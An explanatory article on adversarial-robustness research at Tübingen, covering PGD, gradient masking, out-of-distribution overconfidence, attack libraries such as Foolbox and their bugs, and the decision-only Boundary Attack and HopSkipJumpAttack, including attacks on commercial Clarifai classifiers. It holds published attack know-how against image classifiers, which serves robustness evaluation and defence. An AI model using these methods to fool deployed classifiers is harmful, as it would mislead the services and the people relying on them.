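# Adversarial robustness evaluation and overconfidence far from the training data: research from Tübingen

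## Adversarial examples, confidence and the two Tübingen groups

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. It is trained on labelled examples and then tested for accuracy, the share of new images from the same source that it labels correctly. High accuracy on this test does not reveal two weaknesses. An attacker can often make the classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier also labels images that belong to none of its classes, often with a stated probability close to 100%. Two research groups at the University of Tübingen in southern Germany, led by Matthias Hein and Matthias Bethge, have worked on these weaknesses since 2017. Much of their work concerns how to check whether published robustness figures and classifiers' stated probabilities are reliable.

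### Logits, softmax and confidence

For each image the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. For example, if the classes cat, dog and lorry have logits 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Their sum is 64.7, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the classifier predicts "cat" with 84% confidence. Adding 10 to every logit does not change the probabilities. If every logit is multiplied by 10, the prediction is still "cat", but the confidence rises above 99.999999%.

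Two classifiers that agree on every image can report very different confidences, and the softmax formula does not tie confidence to how often the classifier is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and measured an average confidence of 91%. They attributed such results to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

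### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within agreed limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In an example from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), the image classifier VGG-19 may correctly recognise a tiger cat, then predict a bus after a small, specific change to the pixel values.

The threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may make. Most research uses a ball around the original image. With every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attacker may add any change $\delta$ whose size $\|\delta\|_p$ stays within a budget $\varepsilon$. Size means the largest change to any single value in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, in the $\ell_2$ ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020)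 uses budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

These two budgets permit different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, an attacker may shift every number by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows only about 2.3 steps per value if spread evenly, but the attacker may instead use it all to move one value by half its range. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting such changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since an attacker might instead rotate the image or alter its colours.

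Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model permits. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, and for these balls it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%, and it may be lower because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the other 500 images. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the prediction on a given image, so certificates for 300 of the correctly labeled images would show that robust accuracy is at least 30%. According to Croce and colleagues, certified bounds often lie far below the true robust accuracy, especially when the network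 was not trained with certification in mind, and the attack-based bound is usually much tighter. A weak attack can still leave that bound too high.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. For the cat above, the loss is 0.17 at a probability of 84%, and it would rise to 2.3 if that probability fell to 10%.

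PGD starts at the original image or at a random point within the threat model. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for every value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves each value a small fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and then projects the result back into the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original. After that it repeats the procedure from the new point:

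$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ the true label and $\Pi$ the projection. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the projection is clipping. With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale can reach 108 in four steps, and the projection clips any further increase back to 108.

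Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the main argument for trusting PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist where such attacks would hardly ever find them. PGD as people commonly run it, with one fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, turned out to be weaker than they had conjectured. Its failures led to AutoAttack, a set of automatic attacks from Hein's group.

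### What the attacker can see

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the whole model and can compute its gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the output scores (logits or probabilities) and typically estimates a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Brendel and colleagues argued that decision-based attacks are the realistic case because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. They also discuss transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and tries the same images on the target.

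White-box attacks can use all the information available to other attacks, yet they are sometimes weaker, usually because of gradient masking.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Multiplying the logits by 10 is a simple example. Every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has a factor of either $1 - p_y$ or the probability of a wrong class. At a confidence of 99.999999%, all these factors are almost zero, and the whole gradient may round to exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. PGD then does not move from its current point, although the scaling has changed neither the classifier's decisions nor its adversarial examples.

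Some defences mask gradients by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three ways this happens and found a way round each.

- A defence may pass the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative. If the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the attacker can run the real step forwards and, when computing the gradient, pretend that the step did nothing.
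- A defence may transform the image at random, so that any one gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
- A defence may run a long optimisation on the image before classifying it, which makes the gradients explode or vanish. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so as to avoid differentiating through the loop.

An attack designed for one particular defence in this way is an adaptive attack.

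Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that an attack has got stuck: one-step attacks beat iterative ones; attacks without gradients beat white-box attacks; random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none; allowing larger changes to the image does not help the attacker; and allowing unlimited changes does not bring the attack to 100% success, though any classifier should then fail on every image. They wrote that the list might not cover every case, so an attack that shows none of these signs may still be stuck. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, their work on defences that inject random noise into the network.

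### The broken defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main venues, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks that stayed within each paper's own threat model reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. These figures are for each method alone, although three of the seven papers had proposed combining theirs with adversarial training.

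Adversarial training proved about as robust as first reported. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the attacker changes each training image to make the loss as large as possible, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small. In practice this means running PGD on the training images at every step and training on the results. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in a fresh evaluation. Both figures are well below the 95% that an ordinary network reached on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The method also needs considerably larger networks and was hard to run at the scale of ImageNet (a collection of over a million photographs), and training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives limited protection against other kinds.

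A defence's own paper was therefore weak evidence that it worked, even when the researchers had tried to attack it properly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, judged that it was very difficult to tell good defences from bad ones without an independent test. Nicholas Carlini and others had published guidelines for evaluating robustness in 2019, but Croce and Hein found that papers trying to follow them could still overstate how robust their defences were.

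### Inputs from outside the task

The second weakness, overconfidence far from the training data, can occur without an attacker. In-distribution inputs come from the task the classifier was trained on, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs belong to none of its classes, such as photographs or letters given to a digit classifier. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give driving and medical diagnosis as examples of where this matters, because low confidence on an unfamiliar input could prompt the use of another sensor or a human doctor. They prove that the confidence of ReLU networks, which are built from the function max(0, *t*), almost always approaches 100% as an input moves ever further from the training data.

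An OOD detector gives each input a score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. Researchers mostly report two measures of how well the scores separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Suppose four in-distribution images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD images score 0.95 and 0.50. The in-distribution image scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

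The false positive rate at 95% uses a single threshold instead. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the probability that an OOD input passes as in-distribution when the detector correctly accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. If the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 in-distribution images and 300 of 1,000 OOD images, the rate is 30%. A lower rate is better. A small group of difficult in-distribution images can lower the threshold and raise the rate, so a detector with a good AUROC can still have a poor false positive rate.

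High confidence on out-of-distribution inputs and poor detection are separate faults. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit classifier on images of printed letters, its average confidence was 92%. Real digits tended to score even higher, so confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.85. Confidence can therefore be somewhat useful for ranking inputs even when it is badly misleading as a probability of being right.

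### The people and their groups

Hein holds a professorship of machine learning endowed by the engineering company Bosch, according to the University of Tübingen's *Matthias Hein*. He previously led a group at Saarland University, and an old staff list there includes Francesco Croce as a doctoral student and Maksym Andriushchenko as a research assistant. Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack. They also created RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, with Andriushchenko and others at Princeton and EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Croce finished his doctorate under Hein in 2023 and is now an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland.

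Andriushchenko was Hein's master's student and then did a doctorate at EPFL. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, part of a European network for AI research, reported in *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026) that he returned to the city in September 2025 to build a research group on AI safety and alignment.

Hein's group also produced the OOD work. Julian Bitterwolf co-wrote the theorem on overconfidence, and he and Alexander Meinke developed classifiers with provably low confidence on OOD inputs. Bitterwolf, Hein and Maximilian Müller, who joined as a doctoral student, later re-examined the test sets that researchers use for OOD detection on ImageNet. Maximilian Augustin and Valentyn Boreiko worked on visual counterfactual explanations, which are realistic, minimally changed versions of an image that the classifier assigns to a different class. Boreiko, a mathematician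 trained in Vienna, intended the work for medical diagnosis. The alumni list on the University of Tübingen's page *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein* places Meinke at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Augustin at the French AI company Mistral. It lists Bitterwolf, who left in 2024, as "in stealth mode".

Bethge is professor for computational neuroscience and machine learning at the same university and directs the Tübingen AI Center, according to his profile in the Bethge Lab's *Language Model Agents*. His group produced Foolbox, a software library of attacks, and the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class. Wieland Brendel, then a postdoctoral researcher with Bethge, and Jonas Rauber were joint first authors of the Boundary Attack paper. Brendel became a group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2022 and has been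 a fellow of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen since 2023. Rauber completed a thesis on evaluating and improving adversarial robustness in 2021. The online bibliography *Jonas Rauber* has no entries after that year.

The two groups were never strictly separate. Rauber's bibliography includes a 2020 journal article on an attack that works without gradients and the overestimates of robustness it exposed, and Hein's group announced the same article on its University of Tübingen website. The Bethge Lab lists a 2026 paper co-written by Bethge and Andriushchenko on whether AI agents can carry out the later stages of training a language model.

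## Foolbox and other open-source attack libraries

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack's code as well as on the model. Two teams can both report accuracy under PGD even though their programs take different numbers of steps, start from different points or return different images from the search. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) pointed out that a good result may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack code is weak. CleverHans, the first software library of attacks, provided standard implementations, but for years it worked only with models written in TensorFlow, one of several neural network frameworks.

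Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) reported in *Foolbox* that most attacks still had either no public code or code for only one framework, and that implementations of the same attack differed in so many details that nobody could compare their results directly. These obstacles mattered because no practical attack is sure to find the smallest change that fools a classifier. Rauber and colleagues therefore recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change found for each image.

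### The design of Foolbox

A Foolbox user combines a model, a criterion for success, a distance measure and an attack.

The model wrapper gives every attack the same commands for computing predictions and gradients, whichever framework the model uses, so a researcher has to write an attack only once. Another wrapper combines the predictions of one model with the gradients of another, so an attacker can use a substitute's gradients against a model that has no usable ones. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, version 1.3.0 added preprocessing steps with a gradient of the user's choice, which let users apply the method that Athalye and colleagues used against defenses that clean the input.

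The criterion defines what counts as a successful attack. By default, an attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A user can instead require a particular wrong class, or require that the true class drop out of the five most probable. A classifier that mistakes one breed of dog for a similar one therefore fails under the default criterion but may pass under the top-five criterion.

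The distance measure gives the size of a change to an input. The 2017 version of Foolbox offered the mean squared change, the mean absolute change, the largest change to any value ($\ell_\infty$) and the number of changed values ($\ell_0$). Foolbox divides every change by the range that the inputs may take. Otherwise, a change of 0.03 would be about 8 brightness steps for a model that takes inputs between 0 and 1, but only a small fraction of one step for a model that takes inputs between 0 and 255.

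The attack then searches for the smallest change that meets the criterion and tunes its own settings. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for example, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. Foolbox searches for the smallest amount that fools the model, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. Slower attacks with many settings tune only some of them automatically.

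Rauber and colleagues also asked users to report the Foolbox version, the images, the attacks, any changed settings, the criterion and the distance. Under their rules, versions that differed only in the last part of the version number were supposed to give the same benchmark results. The developers did not always manage this, since two such updates fixed attacks in ways that could change a robustness figure. Version 3.3.1 fixed a serious bug in an attack that adds salt-and-pepper noise, and version 3.3.3 fixed a variant of PGD that was named after the Adam optimiser but did not use it.

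### From smallest distances to a robust-accuracy curve

Suppose two attacks search for the smallest successful change to each of five images. The distances below use the $\ell_\infty$ norm and are in brightness steps out of 255. Image 1 has distance 0 because the classifier already gets it wrong.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
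| 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 20 | 14 |

An image survives a budget $\varepsilon$ if its distance $d_i$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. The measured robust accuracy on $n$ images is therefore

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : d_i > \varepsilon\,\}$$

Under attack A, accuracy is 80% when no change is allowed. It drops to 60% at a budget of 2, 40% at 5, 20% at 9 and 0% at 14. One run of the attack therefore gives the accuracy at every budget, including the usual 8, where it is 40%.

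Attack B also leaves 40% accuracy at a budget of 8, but it fails on image 3 and succeeds on image 4, the reverse of attack A. Taking the smaller distance for each image lowers accuracy at 8 to 20%, which is why Rauber and colleagues advise combining attacks image by image. The combined figure is still only an upper bound, since a third attack might find a smaller change to image 5.

The Foolbox paper summarized the distances by the average smallest distance, which is 6 for attack A and equals the area under the attack's accuracy curve. Other papers report the median, 5 for attack A, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Neither number shows the shape of the curve. If image 5 had a distance of 40 instead of 14, the average would nearly double while accuracy at a budget of 8 stayed the same. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, also object to reporting success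 at one fixed budget, because it doesn't show whether an attack would succeed at larger budgets or is broken.

### The rewrite of 2020

The first version of Foolbox worked with many frameworks because it exchanged data with them through NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, but this made it slower. It also attacked one image at a time, until version 2.0 let most attacks process images in batches.

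Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) rewrote every attack from scratch for version 3 of Foolbox, which they presented in *Foolbox Native*. They replaced NumPy with EagerPy, their own library, which translates one set of commands into the native operations of PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. Attacks now run on whole batches of images inside the model's own framework, and the developers maintain a single copy of each attack's code. Version 3 dropped MXNet, Theano and Lasagne, which the documentation of Foolbox 2.3.0 had listed.

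The way people call an attack changed too. In the example on Foolbox's PyPI page, the user runs PGD with a list of eight budgets between 0 and 1 and learns at which of them the attack succeeds, which gives a set of points on the accuracy curve. The user has to choose the budgets sensibly. Five of the eight in the example are larger than 8/255 or nearly equal to it, which leaves only two non-zero points below that budget.

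### Scope and defaults of the other libraries

Foolbox deals almost entirely with adversarial examples. CleverHans also includes adversarial training, and by version 4.0.0 it supported PyTorch and JAX as well as TensorFlow.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is much broader. Its PyPI release page, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, lists four kinds of threat: evasion (adversarial examples), poisoning (tampering with training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (learning private facts about the training data). The library also includes defences, handles tables, audio and video as well as images, and works with models other than neural networks, such as decision trees.

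Torchattacks, by Hoki Kim, supports only PyTorch, is meant to feel familiar to PyTorch users, and includes AutoAttack. The first example on its PyPI release page, *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, runs PGD with a budget of 8/255 and only four steps of 2/255, just enough to reach the edge of the allowed set. The same page lists a 40-step version among its strong attacks, and the AttackBench experiments allowed about 1,000 steps. Someone who copies the first example into an evaluation will probably overestimate the model's robustness.

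Defaults matter most for attacks with many settings. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times a term that rewards misclassification. If $c$ is too small, the attack finds a tiny change that does not fool the model; if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for a good value. Because this search can take a long time, Torchattacks has the user set $c$ instead, and the user can combine several runs with different values.

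### The same attack from different libraries

The Torchattacks page compares the library with Foolbox and ART on the first 50 CIFAR-10 test images. With $\ell_\infty$ PGD, all three reduce accuracy to 0% on an ordinary network and to 44% and 58% on two adversarially trained ones. With the Carlini–Wagner attack on the first adversarially trained network, accuracy falls to 14% using Torchattacks, 24% using ART and 32% using Foolbox.

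The gap between 14% and 32% is nine of the 50 images, and Kim was comparing his own library with its competitors. The figures are still informative because the Carlini–Wagner attack sets no limit on the size of the change. Surviving images are therefore one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, and they probably show where each search stopped rather than how robust the network is. Foolbox fooled the network less often than Torchattacks but found smaller changes on average (0.41 against 0.61 in $\ell_2$ distance), so it was not simply worse.

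Exact agreement between libraries can also mislead, because they may share a mistake. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found the same error in the PGD code of CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, so an evaluator would learn little by switching between them. The code returns the last image of the search even when an earlier one was better. If the image at step 30 fools the classifier but the final one at step 40 does not, the attack counts as a failure and the measured robust accuracy is too high. Pintor and colleagues called for all defences tested with these implementations to be evaluated again once the developers had fixed the code.

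AttackBench, the largest comparison, covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues collected from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. They ran all of them with default settings on five CIFAR-10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each attack could call the model at most 2,000 times per image, counting predictions and gradient computations separately. The benchmark itself kept the best image from every search, which removes the error that Pintor and colleagues had found.

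Their score, optimality, compares an attack's curve with the curve obtained from the best distance that any attack found for each image. In the five-image example, the combined distances bring accuracy to zero at a budget of 14. The largest possible area up to that budget is $0.8 \times 14 = 11.2$, for an attack that never succeeds. Attack A's area is 6.0 and the combined area is 5.6, so attack A scores

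$$\frac{11.2 - 6.0}{11.2 - 5.6} \approx 93\%$$

Attack B scores 79%. Cinà and colleagues average this score over the models.

The clearest discrepancies concern APGD, a form of PGD from Croce and Hein that adjusts its own step size. Against CIFAR-10 models under the $\ell_1$ threat model, which limits the total size of all changes, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 90.9% for AdvLib, a smaller PyTorch library. ART's version makes five random starts by default, while the other two make one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 calls before the search could try smaller budgets. ART's version might do much better with more calls, so the 26% does not show that its APGD is wrong.

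An attack's original implementation was not always the best choice either. On ImageNet, the original APGD was much weaker than AdvLib's version, scoring 39.1% against 97% under the $\ell_\infty$ threat model and 36.2% against 95.9% under $\ell_2$. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib defaults to a loss computed from ratios of logit differences.

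Foolbox and AdvLib supplied many of the top-ranked implementations. Foolbox also supplied some of the worst, including its version of an attack that Brendel, Bethge and others published in 2019. That implementation found adversarial examples for only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on the size of the change. The attack must start from an image that the model already misclassifies, and the original code crashes if it cannot find one for every image in the batch. No implementation of any attack reached 100% optimality on average, which supports Rauber and colleagues' original advice to combine several attacks.

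### Maintenance in 2025 and 2026

Foolbox still works for many users, but its development has stopped or nearly stopped. PyUp dates its latest release, version 3.3.4, to 4 March 2024. Safety CLI's list of changes for that release includes a wrapper for averaging gradients over random draws and one more attack, but no fix to PGD. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed 29 open issues and no commits, new issues or code contributions over the previous year. It also showed about 13,800 downloads in the preceding month. According to the release page, the developers test with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3 but expect newer versions to work.

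The latest version of Torchattacks, 3.5.1, dates from late 2023. DepScope, which rates the health of software packages, lists one maintainer for it and scores its maintenance 0 out of 25. AdvLib's latest release, 0.2.2, came out in October 2024.

ART is the most active of these libraries. According to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, version 1.20.1 was released on 7 July 2025, and the library was downloaded about 27,700 times in 30 days, twice as often as Foolbox. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* reports that the preceding version added support for recent YOLO object detectors and dropped support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists three critical security holes in versions up to 1.20.1. All three are in the component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on a cluster, and two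 occur because the component runs text from its settings as code. An attacker who controls those settings can take over the machine that runs the robustness test.

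## The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class

Every gradient attack in Foolbox can fail on a model that masks its gradients. The Boundary Attack, which Bethge's group published in 2017, uses no gradients. Rauber and colleagues include its reference implementation in Foolbox.

### An attacker who sees only decisions

Brendel and colleagues assume that the attacker can ask the model for its predicted class and has one altered version of the original image, however heavily altered, that the model misclassifies. Random noise usually works as this image.

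They chose this restricted setting partly because simple defences existed against every other kind of attack. Masking gradients stops white-box attacks, and adding randomness inside the network spoils the estimates of score-based ones. Training on adversarial examples from several substitute models had stopped nearly all transfer attacks in a 2017 competition. But a defence that only hides or distorts gradients does not move the decision boundary, the surface that separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones, so an attacker who sees only decisions can still search for it. Existing simple search methods, such as moving away from the original image in a random direction until the class changes, produced changes orders of magnitude larger than those of gradient attacks.

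### How the search works

PGD starts at the original image and moves away from it. The Boundary Attack starts far away and works its way back:

1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and repeat until the classifier gives a wrong class. If the attacker wants one particular wrong class, start from a real image of that class instead.
2. Take a random sideways step whose length is a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance to the original. Project the result onto the sphere around the original, so that the distance stays the same.
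3. Move towards the original by a fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance.
4. Keep the new image if the classifier still gets it wrong. Otherwise return to the old image and draw again.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the original lies at (0, 0). The classifier is wrong wherever the first value is above 3, so the boundary is a vertical line and the closest adversarial example lies next to (3, 0). Suppose the search has reached the boundary near (3, 4), at a distance of 5. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, so the attack can step sideways in only two directions. With $\delta = 0.1$, a clockwise step leads to about (3.38, 3.68), where the classifier is still wrong. Moving inwards by 5% gives (3.21, 3.50), at a distance of 4.75, and the attack keeps this point. An anticlockwise step leads to (2.59, 4.28), where the classifier is right, so the attack discards it.

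Half of the sideways steps succeed here because the boundary is straight, and the attack uses this fact to set $\delta$. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps leave the classifier wrong, the boundary must curve noticeably within one step, and the attack shortens $\delta$. If about half or more succeed, it lengthens $\delta$. It adjusts $\epsilon$ similarly, based on how often the inward move succeeds. After the clockwise step from (3, 4), the attack can move inwards by up to 11%. Close to (3, 0), the same sideways step allows only about 1.5%, so $\epsilon$ has to shrink as the search nears its goal. The attack has converged when $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

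Real images have far more directions. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so typically only about 0.3% of a random step's length lies along any one chosen direction. Most steps therefore bring the search hardly any closer, and the attack needs a great many.

The end point also depends on chance. When Brendel and colleagues attacked one image ten times, the runs ended at two different solutions, at similar distances from the original. But the attack works with almost any definition of success, including one without a derivative, such as a limit on the number of wrong words in a transcript.

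### Results against gradient-based attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient-based ones: FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps to the nearest class boundary. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. They squared the $\ell_2$ distance for each image, divided it by the number of values in the image, and took the median over the images. A smaller median means a stronger attack.

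| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19, ImageNet (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50, ImageNet (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3, ImageNet (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack found the smallest changes on CIFAR-10 and the second smallest everywhere else. On ResNet-50 its typical change is less than a tenth of one brightness step per value, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The comparison probably favors it slightly, since Brendel and colleagues left the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings. When both attacks had to reach a particular wrong class, the Boundary Attack's changes were larger than Carlini–Wagner's on all three networks tested, by about 5% in $\ell_2$ length on CIFAR-10,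 16% on MNIST and 32% on VGG-19.

The Boundary Attack needs many more queries than attacks that use gradients. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, it used 1.2 million predictions, while DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations, and Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 of each. An attacker who only wants a change that people cannot see can stop much earlier. In one example, the attack started from an image of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries the image clearly looked like a tiger cat, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

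### A distilled network and two commercial classifiers

Brendel and colleagues tested the claim about masked gradients on defensive distillation, a defence from 2015. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, then trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. At test time the defender removes the division, so the logits become $T$ times larger, which masks the gradients just as multiplying every logit by 10 does. Defensive distillation had first appeared to reduce the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%.

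FGSM failed on the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack's score rose only from 3.6 to 4.2 (×10⁻³) on MNIST and from 5.6 to 13 (×10⁻⁶) on CIFAR-10. Even the higher CIFAR-10 score corresponds to an average change to the image of less than one brightness step per value. Carlini and Wagner had already broken distillation by attacking the logits directly, but the Boundary Attack broke it without requiring the attacker to know how the defence worked.

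The group also attacked two online services from the company Clarifai, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. An attack succeeded if the service reported another name or none. For some images the changes were as small as on ImageNet, but most changes scored between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which is roughly 8 to 25 brightness steps per value, and sometimes left visible noise. The test shows that the attack can work on a closed system, but the paper gives no success rate and shows only five images per service, which the researchers selected.

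### Fewer queries

Making a million queries per image is impractical against a real service. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noted that Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours. An operator might also notice a long stream of nearly identical images.

They traced part of the waste to the discarded proposals. A step that lands on the wrong side of the boundary also reveals where the boundary lies, and the Boundary Attack throws this information away. HopSkipJumpAttack first finds a point $x_t$ on the boundary by binary search. It then queries $B$ points at a small radius $r$ around $x_t$, in random directions $u_b$, and averages the directions:

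$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t + r\,u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $\phi$ is $+1$ if the classifier is wrong at that point and $-1$ if it is right. In the two-pixel example, two of the four diagonal directions around (3, 4) point right and have $\phi = +1$, and the two that point left have $\phi = -1$. The average of the directions, weighted by $\phi$, points right, perpendicular to the boundary. The attack moves 5 in that direction in the first round and reaches (8, 4). A binary search along the line back to the original then finds the boundary at (3, 1.5), so one round cuts the distance from 5 to 3.35. In practice the attack starts with 100 directions per round and uses more in later rounds. It also subtracts the mean $\phi$ from each $\phi$, which reduces the noise when $x_t$ lies slightly off the boundary.

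Each cell below gives the median $\ell_2$ distance for the Boundary Attack, then for HopSkipJumpAttack. Both attacks used the same images and starting points, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, any wrong class | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, any wrong class | 36.86 / 9.75 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 2.71 / 0.84 |
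| ImageNet ResNet-50, chosen class | 87.49 / 71.99 | 82.91 / 38.79 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

Neither attack had finished on ImageNet. The 2017 ResNet-50 result, after more than a million queries, converts to a distance of about 0.12. HopSkipJumpAttack still needed tens of thousands of queries to make an ImageNet model predict a chosen class without visibly changing the image.

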